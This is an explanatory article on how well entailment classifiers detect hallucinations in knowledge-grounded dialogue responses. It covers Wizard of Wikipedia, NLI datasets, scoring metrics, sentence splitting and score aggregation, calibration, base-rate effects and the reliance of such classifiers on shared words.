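# How reliably entailment classifiers detect hallucinations in dialogue responses

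## The task: checking a response against its source

An entailment classifier is a language model that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Researchers and developers use these classifiers to detect hallucinations in chatbots by comparing a source the chatbot received, such as a Wikipedia excerpt or the output of a search tool, with the chatbot's response. If the classifier judges that the response does not follow from the source, it flags the response. The method needs no human reader and is still in use. *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents rather than dialogue, runs each factual claim in a draft through an entailment classifier and sends a section back for revision when too many claims fail.

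It is unclear how often a detector's flags are correct, largely because it may rely on words shared by the response and its source. A detector that does so will miss factual errors in responses that reuse the source's wording and wrongly flag accurate paraphrases.

### Conversations tied to a passage

At each turn of a knowledge-grounded dialogue, the system receives the conversation so far, called the dialogue history, and a text called the knowledge passage. Its response has to fit the history and take its facts from the passage. A checker can therefore compare the response with the passage, whereas open-ended small talk has no source to check against.

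The standard collection of such conversations is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), which paired crowdworkers as an apprentice and a wizard. The apprentice chats freely about a topic and tries to learn about it. The wizard plays the expert and, before each turn, sees the first paragraphs of the top seven Wikipedia articles that a search system retrieved for the last two turns, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. That comes to about 61 candidate sentences per turn. The wizard clicks the one sentence most relevant to the reply, or "no sentence used", and then types the reply. Wizards chose "no sentence used" 6.2% of the time.

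The collection holds 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues collected it to train systems that could take over the wizard's role. The click is the valuable part for studying hallucination, because it records which sentence the wizard had in mind when replying.

The instructions told wizards not to parrot what they read. In one dialogue the chosen Wikipedia sentence mentions that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues, and the wizard's reply is that "lifeguards also help with other sorts of emergencies, like mountain rescues". So rewording is part of the assignment, and a checker that marks it down penalises wizards for doing their job. (Wizards also threw in opinions and stories with no basis in the chosen sentence, which causes trouble of its own.)

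### What counts as a hallucination

An invented example will help. Let the knowledge passage be: "The museum opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1998."

A response can either contradict this passage, as in "The museum opened in 1998", or add something that the passage neither confirms nor rules out, as in "The museum opened in 1932 with a show of Dutch paintings". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call the contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and the unsupported addition an extrinsic one. In one of their dialogue examples, the input to a hotel-booking system lists the Pickwick Hotel with a moderate price range. Giving the price range as high is an intrinsic hallucination, and placing the hotel in San Diego is an extrinsic one.

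For a detector's purposes, a response is hallucinated if at least one of its claims contradicts the passage or lacks support in it. A response is supported if all its factual content follows from the passage. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) tried finer categories in a pilot, separating contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries difficult to define and annotate.

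Whether a response is true is a separate question from whether its source supports it. The Pickwick Hotel might really be in San Diego, and the museum might really have opened with Dutch paintings, but each response is still a hallucination because nothing in its source backs it. If the museum opened in 1931 and the passage has 1932 by mistake, a response that gives 1932 is supported but false. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world.

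The narrow definition counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, which may seem harsh. Ji and colleagues concede that such statements can make a text more informative, and they note that people tolerate them more in dialogue than in summaries, since a chatbot should also be engaging. But the narrow definition is practical because a judge needs only the source and the response (and sometimes the dialogue history), whereas judging truth takes outside evidence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this definition into a test for human annotators. A statement s passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. Rashkin and colleagues leave P's trustworthiness to a separate evaluation.

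Some responses can be checked only after context from earlier turns is added. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was at its release. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues use the earlier turns to expand this reply to the claim that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage with his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports the claim, although it never states his age at the release. A checker therefore has to handle missing context and make some inferences, in this case a subtraction.

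*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) sets a similar standard for chatbots meant to inform. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues count as hallucination any information that the documents neither state nor allow a reader to infer, including invented personal traits, such as a chatbot's "I love dogs, too!"

### Entailment, neutral, contradiction

Checking a response against its source closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), a task that language-processing researchers worked on well before chatbots of this kind and used to call recognising textual entailment. The task is to take one text, the premise, as given and judge another, the hypothesis, against it. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the definition that Dagan and colleagues gave in 2006: a text entails a hypothesis if, typically, a human who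 reads the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The relation is directional. "The museum opened in 1932" entails "The museum opened before 1940", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

The words "typically" and "most likely" make this looser than logical proof. Consider a response to the museum passage:

Response A: "It first welcomed visitors in the early thirties."

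If "It" refers to the museum, the passage entails Response A in the sense that NLI uses, because an ordinary reader would infer the response from the passage. The inference is not strictly logical, since a museum could open in 1932 and have no visitors until 1940.

NLI labels a pair of texts as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. An entailment classifier outputs a probability for each label, and it learns from large collections of pairs that people have written and labelled.

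Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the SNLI dataset, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, by showing workers a photo caption without the photo. The workers wrote one alternative caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the example answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This yielded 570,152 pairs. The couch caption is a contradiction only if both captions describe the same dogs at the same moment, and the photo setting encouraged workers to assume this. Without that assumption, a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic could be different boats. Checking a response against a passage relies on the same assumption, since "the museum" must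 be the same one in both.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built **MNLI**, also called MultiNLI, by applying almost the same method to ten genres of American English, including government reports, travel guides, fiction, telephone calls and face-to-face conversation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* describes the collection, which has about 433,000 pairs. Its premises average 22 words, which is longer than photo captions but still short.

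To build the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a classifier would mislabel. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, and had up to ten attempts (five in the first round). Other workers then checked the successful hypotheses. Three rounds against progressively stronger classifiers produced 162,865 training pairs, about half of them on Wikipedia passages. In one pair, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The classifier labeled this pair entailment instead of contradiction, the writer's label.

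NLI can be applied to hallucination detection by using the knowledge passage as the premise and the response as the hypothesis. Entailment then corresponds to a supported response, contradiction to an intrinsic hallucination, and neutral to an extrinsic one. A detector that only has to separate supported from hallucinated responses can merge the last two labels. Rashkin and colleagues did this in *Increasing Faithfulness*, with a classifier trained on MNLI, because they cared only about whether the evidence entailed the response.

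Entailment classification matches the task of checking a response less closely than its labels imply. People wrote the hypotheses in all three collections on request, mostly as plain statements about a described situation, and none is a reply to a conversation partner. MNLI does include speech, but only as premises. A wizard's turn may mix a greeting, a fact, a personal aside and a question, and the training pairs don't establish which label such a mixture should get.

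### Scoring a detector

Papers on hallucination detection report results in half a dozen measures, and the choice of measure can change which detector looks better. In an invented test of 100 responses, 20 are hallucinated and 80 are supported. A detector flags 24 responses, of which 12 are hallucinated and 12 are false alarms. It lets the other 76 through, of which 68 are supported and 8 are missed hallucinations.

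| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are hallucinated | 12 / 24 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags | 12 / 20 = 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 on hallucinated and the F1 on supported responses | (0.55 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.71 |
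| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recall on hallucinated and the recall on supported responses | (0.60 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.725 |

For supported responses, the same counts give a precision of 68/76 (0.89), a recall of 68/80 (0.85) and an F1 of 0.87.

The table omits ordinary accuracy because a detector that never flagged anything would label 80 of the 100 responses correctly, as many as this detector does. Its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5, the score expected from a coin toss. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that balanced accuracy, which it calls macro recall, stays the same when the mix of classes changes. Precision, however, depends on the mix. If the test had 80 hallucinated responses instead of 20, alongside the same 80 faithful ones, a detector with the same error rates would flag 48 hallucinations and still raise twelve false alarms. Its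 precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. High precision on a test set with many hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a detector will be precise on a chatbot that rarely hallucinates.

Opitz also points out that two formulas are called macro F1. The second takes the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and the averaged recall. For the detector above, both round to 0.71, but they can differ by up to 0.5, so macro F1 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

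Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. A detector with a recall of 0.85 on hallucinated responses and 0.60 on supported ones would also score 0.725, but it would raise 32 false alarms instead of 12. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found a similar difference between GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained specifically to judge whether a document supports a claim. The two had the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, which contains long answers to questions rather than dialogue. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the specialised checker's rates were nearly the reverse.

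All these measures require a threshold, the suspicion score above which the detector flags a response. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one. For example, if two hallucinated responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5.

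### Counting shared words

The crudest detector needs no training. It measures how many of the response's words also occur in the passage and treats low overlap as suspicious. Unigram precision is the share of the response's single words that occur in the passage, and ROUGE-2 precision is the share of its two-word sequences that do. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a package that scored computer-written summaries by their overlap with human-written ones. To measure faithfulness, researchers compare the text with its source instead. These word-overlap measures are different from the precision of a detector's flags.

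Now set a second response beside the first.

Response B: "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932."

B has both years wrong, yet all eleven of its words occur in the passage, so its unigram precision is 11/11, or 1.00. Only two of A's eight words, "in" and "the", occur there, so its precision is 2/8, or 0.25. Matching longer sequences barely helps. All of B's ten two-word sequences except "1998 and" are in the passage, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 0.90. None of A's seven are, so it scores 0. A third variant, which Ji and colleagues describe as Knowledge F1, is the harmonic mean of unigram precision and the share of the passage's words that reappear in the response. A scores 0.21 (from 2/8 and 2/11) and B scores 1.00.

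All of these measures rank the hallucinated response above the supported one, so word overlap has an AUROC of 0 as a detector on this pair.

The museum pair is contrived, but the weakness it shows in overlap scores is real. Rashkin and colleagues, who used unigram precision in *Increasing Faithfulness*, noted that dropping the word "not" changes the meaning but leaves the score high. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which concerns biomedical claims rather than dialogue, uses overlap scores only to spot wholesale copying, empty evidence and gross mismatches, because they cannot tell a faithful paraphrase from a hallucinated sentence with the same terminology. Even human wizards make milder versions of the error in Response B. Wikipedia describes bacon ice cream as the result of adding bacon to egg custard and freezing the mixture. One wizard used nearly the same words to describe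 a different recipe, writing that people "add bacon and even egg custard to the freezing mixture".

Word overlap is still useful evidence. Rashkin and colleagues found that their automatic measures, including unigram precision, correlated with human ratings of the responses. Copying is a fairly safe way to stay faithful, so counting shared words can seem to work fairly well on ordinary data. This also makes it hard to know what a trained classifier has learned. In one experiment, they steered a dialogue model, T5, toward responses with high unigram precision and changed nothing else. On Wizard of Wikipedia, average unigram precision rose from 64% to 76%, and the share of responses that the MNLI classifier labelled as entailed rose from 44% to 61%. The classifier may have detected that the extra copying made the responses more faithful, or it may simply be more likely to label copied text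 as entailed. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Pairs like A and B can distinguish them, because a classifier that tracks meaning will score A higher, while one that tracks vocabulary will score B higher.

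## From entailment probabilities to a hallucination flag

An entailment classifier returns three probabilities for one premise and one hypothesis. A developer wants to know whether a whole response contains a hallucination, and that response may make several claims and draw on a long passage. The developer therefore has to decide what goes into the premise, how to split the passage and the response, how to combine the scores and where to set the threshold. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of classifier, because the same probabilities can lead to a flag under one rule and a pass under another.

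### Passage, dialogue history or both

Some responses can't be checked against the knowledge passage without the earlier turns. "It closed in 1998", for example, is unclear until we know what "it" refers to. The safer approach is to use the dialogue history only to complete the response, replacing "it" with "the museum", and then compare the completed response with the passage alone, as Rashkin and colleagues did with the George Harrison reply. If the history is added to the premise instead, a user's mistake can count as support for the response. Suppose the passage dates the museum's opening to 1932, the user writes "The museum opened in 1940, right?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, in 1940." The classifier may then find the reply supported because the premise includes the user's message.

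Earlier turns do make a good premise for checking whether a chatbot contradicts itself, which is a different check. Welleck, Weston and colleagues turned it into an NLI task in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Workers reduced each character sentence to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog) for "I have a pet dog", and the researchers matched triples to utterances automatically. Two sentences with the same triple form an entailment pair. Changing part of a triple gives a contradiction, so "i have a brother and 3 sisters" contradicts "i have a brother and four sisters".

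The resulting dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs. Its definition of contradiction is loose. For example, "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" count as contradictory because the same character is unlikely to say both, although a person could be both.

Welleck and colleagues used their classifier to choose between candidate replies. It compares each candidate with every character sentence. If it labels any of these pairs as contradictions, the candidate gets a penalty based on the highest confidence among those contradictions. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. In 100 conversations per system, human raters marked 25% of utterances as contradictory without the check and 16% with it, after an adjustment for strict and lenient raters.

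A classifier trained on ordinary NLI data, SNLI's photo captions, labelled only 47% of these pairs correctly, against 90% for the same architecture trained on Dialogue NLI. Welleck and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between captions and conversation, but the looser definition of contradiction probably contributed too.

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) moved beyond character sentences to contradictions of any kind in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They paid workers to continue existing dialogues, some from Wizard of Wikipedia, so that the last turn contradicted something said earlier. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 such dialogues and an equal number without contradictions. They used it to compare two ways of building the premise.

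One way joins all the earlier turns into a single premise. The other pairs the last turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker and keeps the highest result:

P(contradiction) = max over earlier turns u of P(last turn contradicts u)

The table gives the accuracy of both on three test sets, using the same language model (RoBERTa) trained on DECODE.

| Test set | Whole dialogue as one premise | Pairs of utterances |
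|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by workers | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Workers' dialogues with the contradicted turns removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-dialogue version does better on dialogues like those in its training data but falls 15 points behind on real chatbot conversations. The last row shows a likely reason. With the contradicted turns removed, the right answer is always "no contradiction", yet the whole-dialogue version still reported a contradiction about two times in three. It had evidently learned to respond to how workers write a contradictory last turn, even when no earlier turn conflicts with it. Nie and colleagues concede that the pairing approach cannot link a pronoun to something the other speaker mentioned.

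*MoCoRP* (2025) describes later research that used both datasets to keep chatbots in character. But neither dataset helps much with detecting unsupported additions. A reply that invents a show of Dutch paintings contradicts nothing said earlier, so a contradiction check against the history misses it. The rest of the pipeline therefore uses the knowledge passage as its premise.

### Splitting the response and the passage

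Pairing also works for sources, and its best-known form comes from work on news summaries. Early attempts to check summaries with entailment classifiers did barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was because the classifiers had been trained on single sentences but were applied to whole articles.

In their illustration, a classifier that reads a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary as two blocks gives a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the article supports the summary's last sentence. Their method, SummaC, runs the classifier on every combination of an article sentence and a summary sentence instead. For the same example, the entailment probabilities are:

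| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the support from the best article sentence, and averages these values over the summary. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j, and the output has N sentences, then:

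support = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

Here that gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence the score would be 0.985.

How much the splitting helps depends on the classifier. With one trained only on MNLI, balanced accuracy on six collections of news summaries rose from 56.4% for whole texts to 70.3% for sentence pairs. With a classifier trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, the score was 72.1% either way. Splitting therefore seems to help mainly when the classifier is weak. Comparing blocks of two article sentences with single summary sentences did slightly better with both classifiers (71.2% and 72.5%), but Laban and colleagues still recommend sentence pairs. Comparing single article sentences with a whole summary gave only 58.7% with the MNLI classifier, since one sentence rarely supports everything in a summary.

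These results are for summaries. In dialogue, there may be no knowledge passage to split, since in Wizard of Wikipedia it can be the single sentence that the wizard clicked. The response is harder to divide because even one sentence can contain both a supported claim and an invented one. For example, "The museum opened in 1932 with a show of Dutch paintings" gets a single entailment probability, so a reader can't tell from the score which half is wrong.

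Some detectors therefore use a language model to break the response into separate claims before the entailment classifier checks them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) introduced one such detector, HallDetect. It prompts the language model to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim is implausible. Otherwise, the model might correct a wrong date while extracting a claim, and the classifier would then have no error to detect.

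The extraction step also introduces errors. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, so any others go unchecked. Pronouns are common in short conversational replies, and Oukelmoun and colleagues identify them as the main bottleneck. When splitting separates a pronoun from the word it refers to, the classifier can report a contradiction that isn't there.

HallDetect divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and compares each claim with all of them, up to 31 parts. A large part can contain evidence that spans several sentences, and a small part can reveal a contradiction confined to one sentence. Fixed windows require less computation but lose evidence that crosses a boundary.

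### Combining the scores

After these steps each claim has a score, and the detector has to merge them. *HalluScan*'s NLI detector uses the plainest rule. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, pairs each claim with the most similar piece of evidence, takes the entailment probability P, and computes:

hallucination score = 1 − (1/N) × Σⱼ P(claim j follows from its evidence)

This is close to SummaC turned upside down, except that similarity picks the evidence instead of the entailment classifier.

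Averaging entailment probabilities across sentences can hide an unsupported claim. If a response has two sentences with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, their average is 0.525, so a detector that only flags averages below 0.5 would not flag the response.

| Rule | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | √(0.95 × 0.10) = 0.31 | Flagged |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Flagged |

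A response is defined as hallucinated if it contains at least one unsupported claim, so the minimum entailment probability matches the definition, unlike the mean. A stricter threshold on the mean would catch this response but miss a longer one, since nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.10 still average 0.865.

Yet when Laban and colleagues tried both on news summaries, the minimum had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, against 72.1% for the mean. They don't explain the gap, but classifier errors could produce it. Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly giving each supported claim a low score, independently of the others. Under the minimum rule, a supported response with two claims then has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and one with ten claims has about a 40% chance. Averaging makes these false flags less likely, but it can also hide a real error among supported claims. Which problem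 is worse depends on the length of the responses and how often the classifier is wrong, and the minimum should suit chatbot replies of one or two sentences better than long summaries.

Laban and colleagues also tried a trained version that uses the entailment probabilities from all the source sentences, not just the best one. It sorts each output sentence's probabilities into 50 bins, applies a learned weight to each bin, and still averages the results over the output's sentences. This version reached 74.4% on the same summaries.

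HallDetect sits near the strict end. For each claim it finds the part of the source that most strongly supports the claim and, separately, the part that most strongly contradicts it, and subtracts the contradiction probability:

claim score s = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim score is zero or negative, the hallucination score becomes 1. A score of 0.5 or more flags the response.

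Oukelmoun and colleagues give an example of this with illustrative probabilities and an article about a city's transit plan. The article reports that the mayor praised the plan and that a council member voted against it. The claim that the council approved $4.2 million for the light-rail line scores 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The claim that the mayor opposed the expansion scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. That one contradicted claim would flag the response even if nine others were perfect. Under *HalluScan*'s averaging rule, nine claims with an entailment probability of 0.93 and one with 0.18 would have a mean of 0.855, and the response would pass.

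Oukelmoun and colleagues say that a single confidently contradicted claim flags the response, but their formula can flag a response without a confident contradiction. The third claim in their example, that the new stations will have underground parking, has an entailment probability of 0.06 and a contradiction probability of only 0.21, yet its score of −0.15 is enough to flag the response. The flag is correct here because the claim appears nowhere in the article. But the contradiction probability is the maximum over as many as 31 parts of the source, and each extra part adds another chance of a stray high value.

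The results fit this reading. On summaries of news articles, comparing each whole summary with its whole article, using the same classifier, caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of the flags were correct. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. HallDetect splits both the output and the source, so it is unclear which split raised the recall. Its one test on "dialogue" used TofuEval, a dataset of conversation summaries, not chatbot responses. Its best F1 there was 0.36, with 22% of flags correct.

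### Calibration, thresholds and abstention

A fixed threshold of 0.5 would be easy to defend if the scores were calibrated. In a calibrated detector, for example, about 80% of the responses given a hallucination probability of 0.8 are hallucinated. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed share of hallucinations, weighted by bin size.

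Raw entailment scores can be poorly calibrated. In Cherif's tests on question answering with small language models, the NLI detector had an expected calibration error of 0.37, and 74% of its scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0 regardless of the true label. Cherif attributes this to the classifier assigning high entailment to fluent text. Under the formula above, high entailment should push the hallucination score toward 0, so this explanation works only if the reported scores are entailment scores. Whichever type of score they are, a threshold of 0.5 does little to separate answers when most scores are close to 1.

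*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) adds a second, much simpler model on top of the entailment classifiers. The detector cuts the source and the output into windows of 320 tokens (word pieces) and runs two entailment classifiers on pairs of windows. Its features are the maximum and mean of the resulting probabilities, the lengths of the texts, and two measures of word overlap. For dialogue and summaries, a logistic regression combines these features into one score. The detector therefore takes shared words into account by design, even if its entailment classifiers do not.

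The next step calibrates the score with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed hallucination rates. This can make a score of 0.8 correspond to an 80% chance of hallucination. But because the curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, a hallucinated response that the detector scored below a supported one cannot end up above it.

To set the threshold t, Goswami and Kurra maximise F1 under a condition on precision:

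t* = the t with the highest F1(t), subject to precision(t) ≥ 0.70

The detector can also abstain on the roughly one-tenth of responses where its prediction is least certain. A developer could pass these to a human reader. All the results below come from HaluEval, a benchmark of generated hallucinations with a separate part for each task.

| Task | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision with abstention | F1 with abstention |
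|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.783 | 0.724 |
| Summaries | 0.377 | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

Dialogue is the hardest of the three by every measure. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that half of the dialogue examples are hallucinated. Flagging every example would therefore give an F1 of 0.67, so the detector's F1 of 0.739 is a modest improvement. Abstention raises precision on dialogue by almost eight points, but F1 falls to 0.724, which implies that recall drops from 0.78 to about 0.67.

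Goswami and Kurra attribute the weak dialogue result to the fixed windows, which cannot capture references across a long conversation. This is plausible, but they didn't try other window sizes. They also report an expected calibration error of only 0.013 on dialogue. By their description, they fitted the calibration curve to the same predictions they used to measure the error, so the error on new data is probably higher.

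A threshold that works on one set of responses may fail on another. Cherif chose thresholds on one kind of question, applied them to others, and averaged the results over six detection methods. Thresholds chosen on science questions, where 93% of the answers were hallucinated, gave an F1 of 0.85 on science questions but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where 2.5% were hallucinated. Flagging every commonsense answer would have given an F1 of about 0.05. Part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to be low when hallucinations are rare. But the drop also means that a threshold tuned on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide for a chatbot that rarely hallucinates.

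### How often a flag is correct

A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate (the share of responses that are hallucinated) matters. A chatbot gives 1,000 responses, and 10% of them are hallucinated. The detector catches 80% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 20% of the supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80.

| | Hallucinated | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
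| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flagged responses, 80 (31%) are hallucinated. The rest are false alarms, which are common because supported responses outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 20% to about 9% without missing more hallucinations. Only 20 of the 740 unflagged responses (2.7%) are hallucinated, so a pass is more reliable than a flag.

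In DECODE, Nie and colleagues tested their best contradiction detector on balanced test sets and on every chatbot utterance in 764 conversations. Of those 8,933 utterances, 381 (about 4%) were contradictions. The detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the other utterances. With the same error rates on a balanced test set, about 88% of its flags would have been correct.

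The same calculation makes the HALT-RAG result less impressive. Its dialogue detector had a precision of 0.706 when half the responses were hallucinated, which implies that it wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones. With those error rates and a base rate of 10%, its precision would be 0.21. The detector meets the condition that precision be at least 0.70 only for the benchmark's mix of responses. The calibration also holds only for that mix, because a curve fitted where half the responses are hallucinated will overstate the risk where few are.

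### Estimating the true hallucination rate

The flagged share is also a poor estimate of how often the chatbot hallucinates. In the example it is 26%, while the true rate is 10%. If the detector's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Let r be the true hallucination rate, TPR the detector's recall on hallucinated responses (the true-positive rate) and FPR the share of supported responses that it flags (the false-positive rate). Then:

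flagged rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example, r = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which matches the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and it works the same way for an entailment classifier. It corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which flagged responses are the 180 false alarms.

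In practice TPR and FPR are estimates from responses that people have labelled, and their uncertainty carries over. If n is the number of unlabelled responses behind the flagged rate f, and people have labelled h hallucinated and s supported responses, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate becomes:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/s + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h] / (TPR − FPR)²

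With 1,000 responses and 100 labelled examples each of supported and hallucinated ones, the estimate in the example is 10% plus or minus about 13 percentage points, which barely narrows down the true rate. With 1,000 labelled examples of each, the margin is still about 6 points. Most of the uncertainty in the smaller sample comes from the false-positive rate, because most responses are supported. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then splitting the remaining labels unequally between the two kinds. In the example, labelling 180 supported and 20 hallucinated responses would reduce the margin to about 10 points with the same 200 labels.

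The correction can also fail in obvious ways. If the detector flagged only 15% of responses, below its supposed false-positive rate of 20%, the formula would return −8%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same failure for medical tests. If TPR and FPR are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags don't distinguish hallucinated responses from others. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report this case in *Catching One in Five*. A food-ordering agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

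Less visible failures come from the formula's assumption that the detector's error rates on the labelled examples also hold for the responses under study. Lee and colleagues show that this assumption can hold even if the share of hallucinations changes, as long as the detector's verdict depends only on whether a response is hallucinated, and not on which chatbot wrote it or in what style.

If the labelled hallucinations are blatant and the chatbot's are subtle, the assumed TPR is too high and the corrected rate is too low. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) warns of it for antibody surveys. In the example, a detector that catches only 50% of the chatbot's hallucinations would flag 23% of its responses. Correcting that figure with the assumed TPR of 80% would give a hallucination rate of 5%, half the true rate.

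Comparing two chatbots is even riskier because the detector may make different errors on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In these tests, using one model's error rates to correct both models' results could put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. Fiedler shows that the bias from such a mismatch grows as the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates shrinks, because the correction formula divides by that difference.

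For entailment classifiers, a change in wording is the obvious way to violate the assumption. Suppose a developer measures the classifier's error rates on a chatbot that stays close to its source's phrasing, then applies them to one that paraphrases freely. If the classifier tends to flag faithful paraphrases, its false-positive rate might rise from 20% to 30%. With 10% of responses hallucinated and 80% of those caught, it would now flag 35% of all responses, and the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate would be 25%.

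## Why entailment classifiers rely on shared words

An entailment classifier can learn to use any feature that tends to go with a label in its training pairs, such as shared words, even if the feature has little to do with inference. A worker who has to write something definitely true based on a photo caption can simply shorten the caption. In one SNLI pair, "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" entails "A little kid in blue sledding."

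### The cue in the training data

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label is entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and something else in 261. A classifier that answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis had no new words would therefore be right on 89% of them. If the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, the same rule would be right on 95% of pairs (1,274 of 1,346).

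In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get these right with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, out of almost 393,000, from which it can learn that the same words can mean something else in a different order. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

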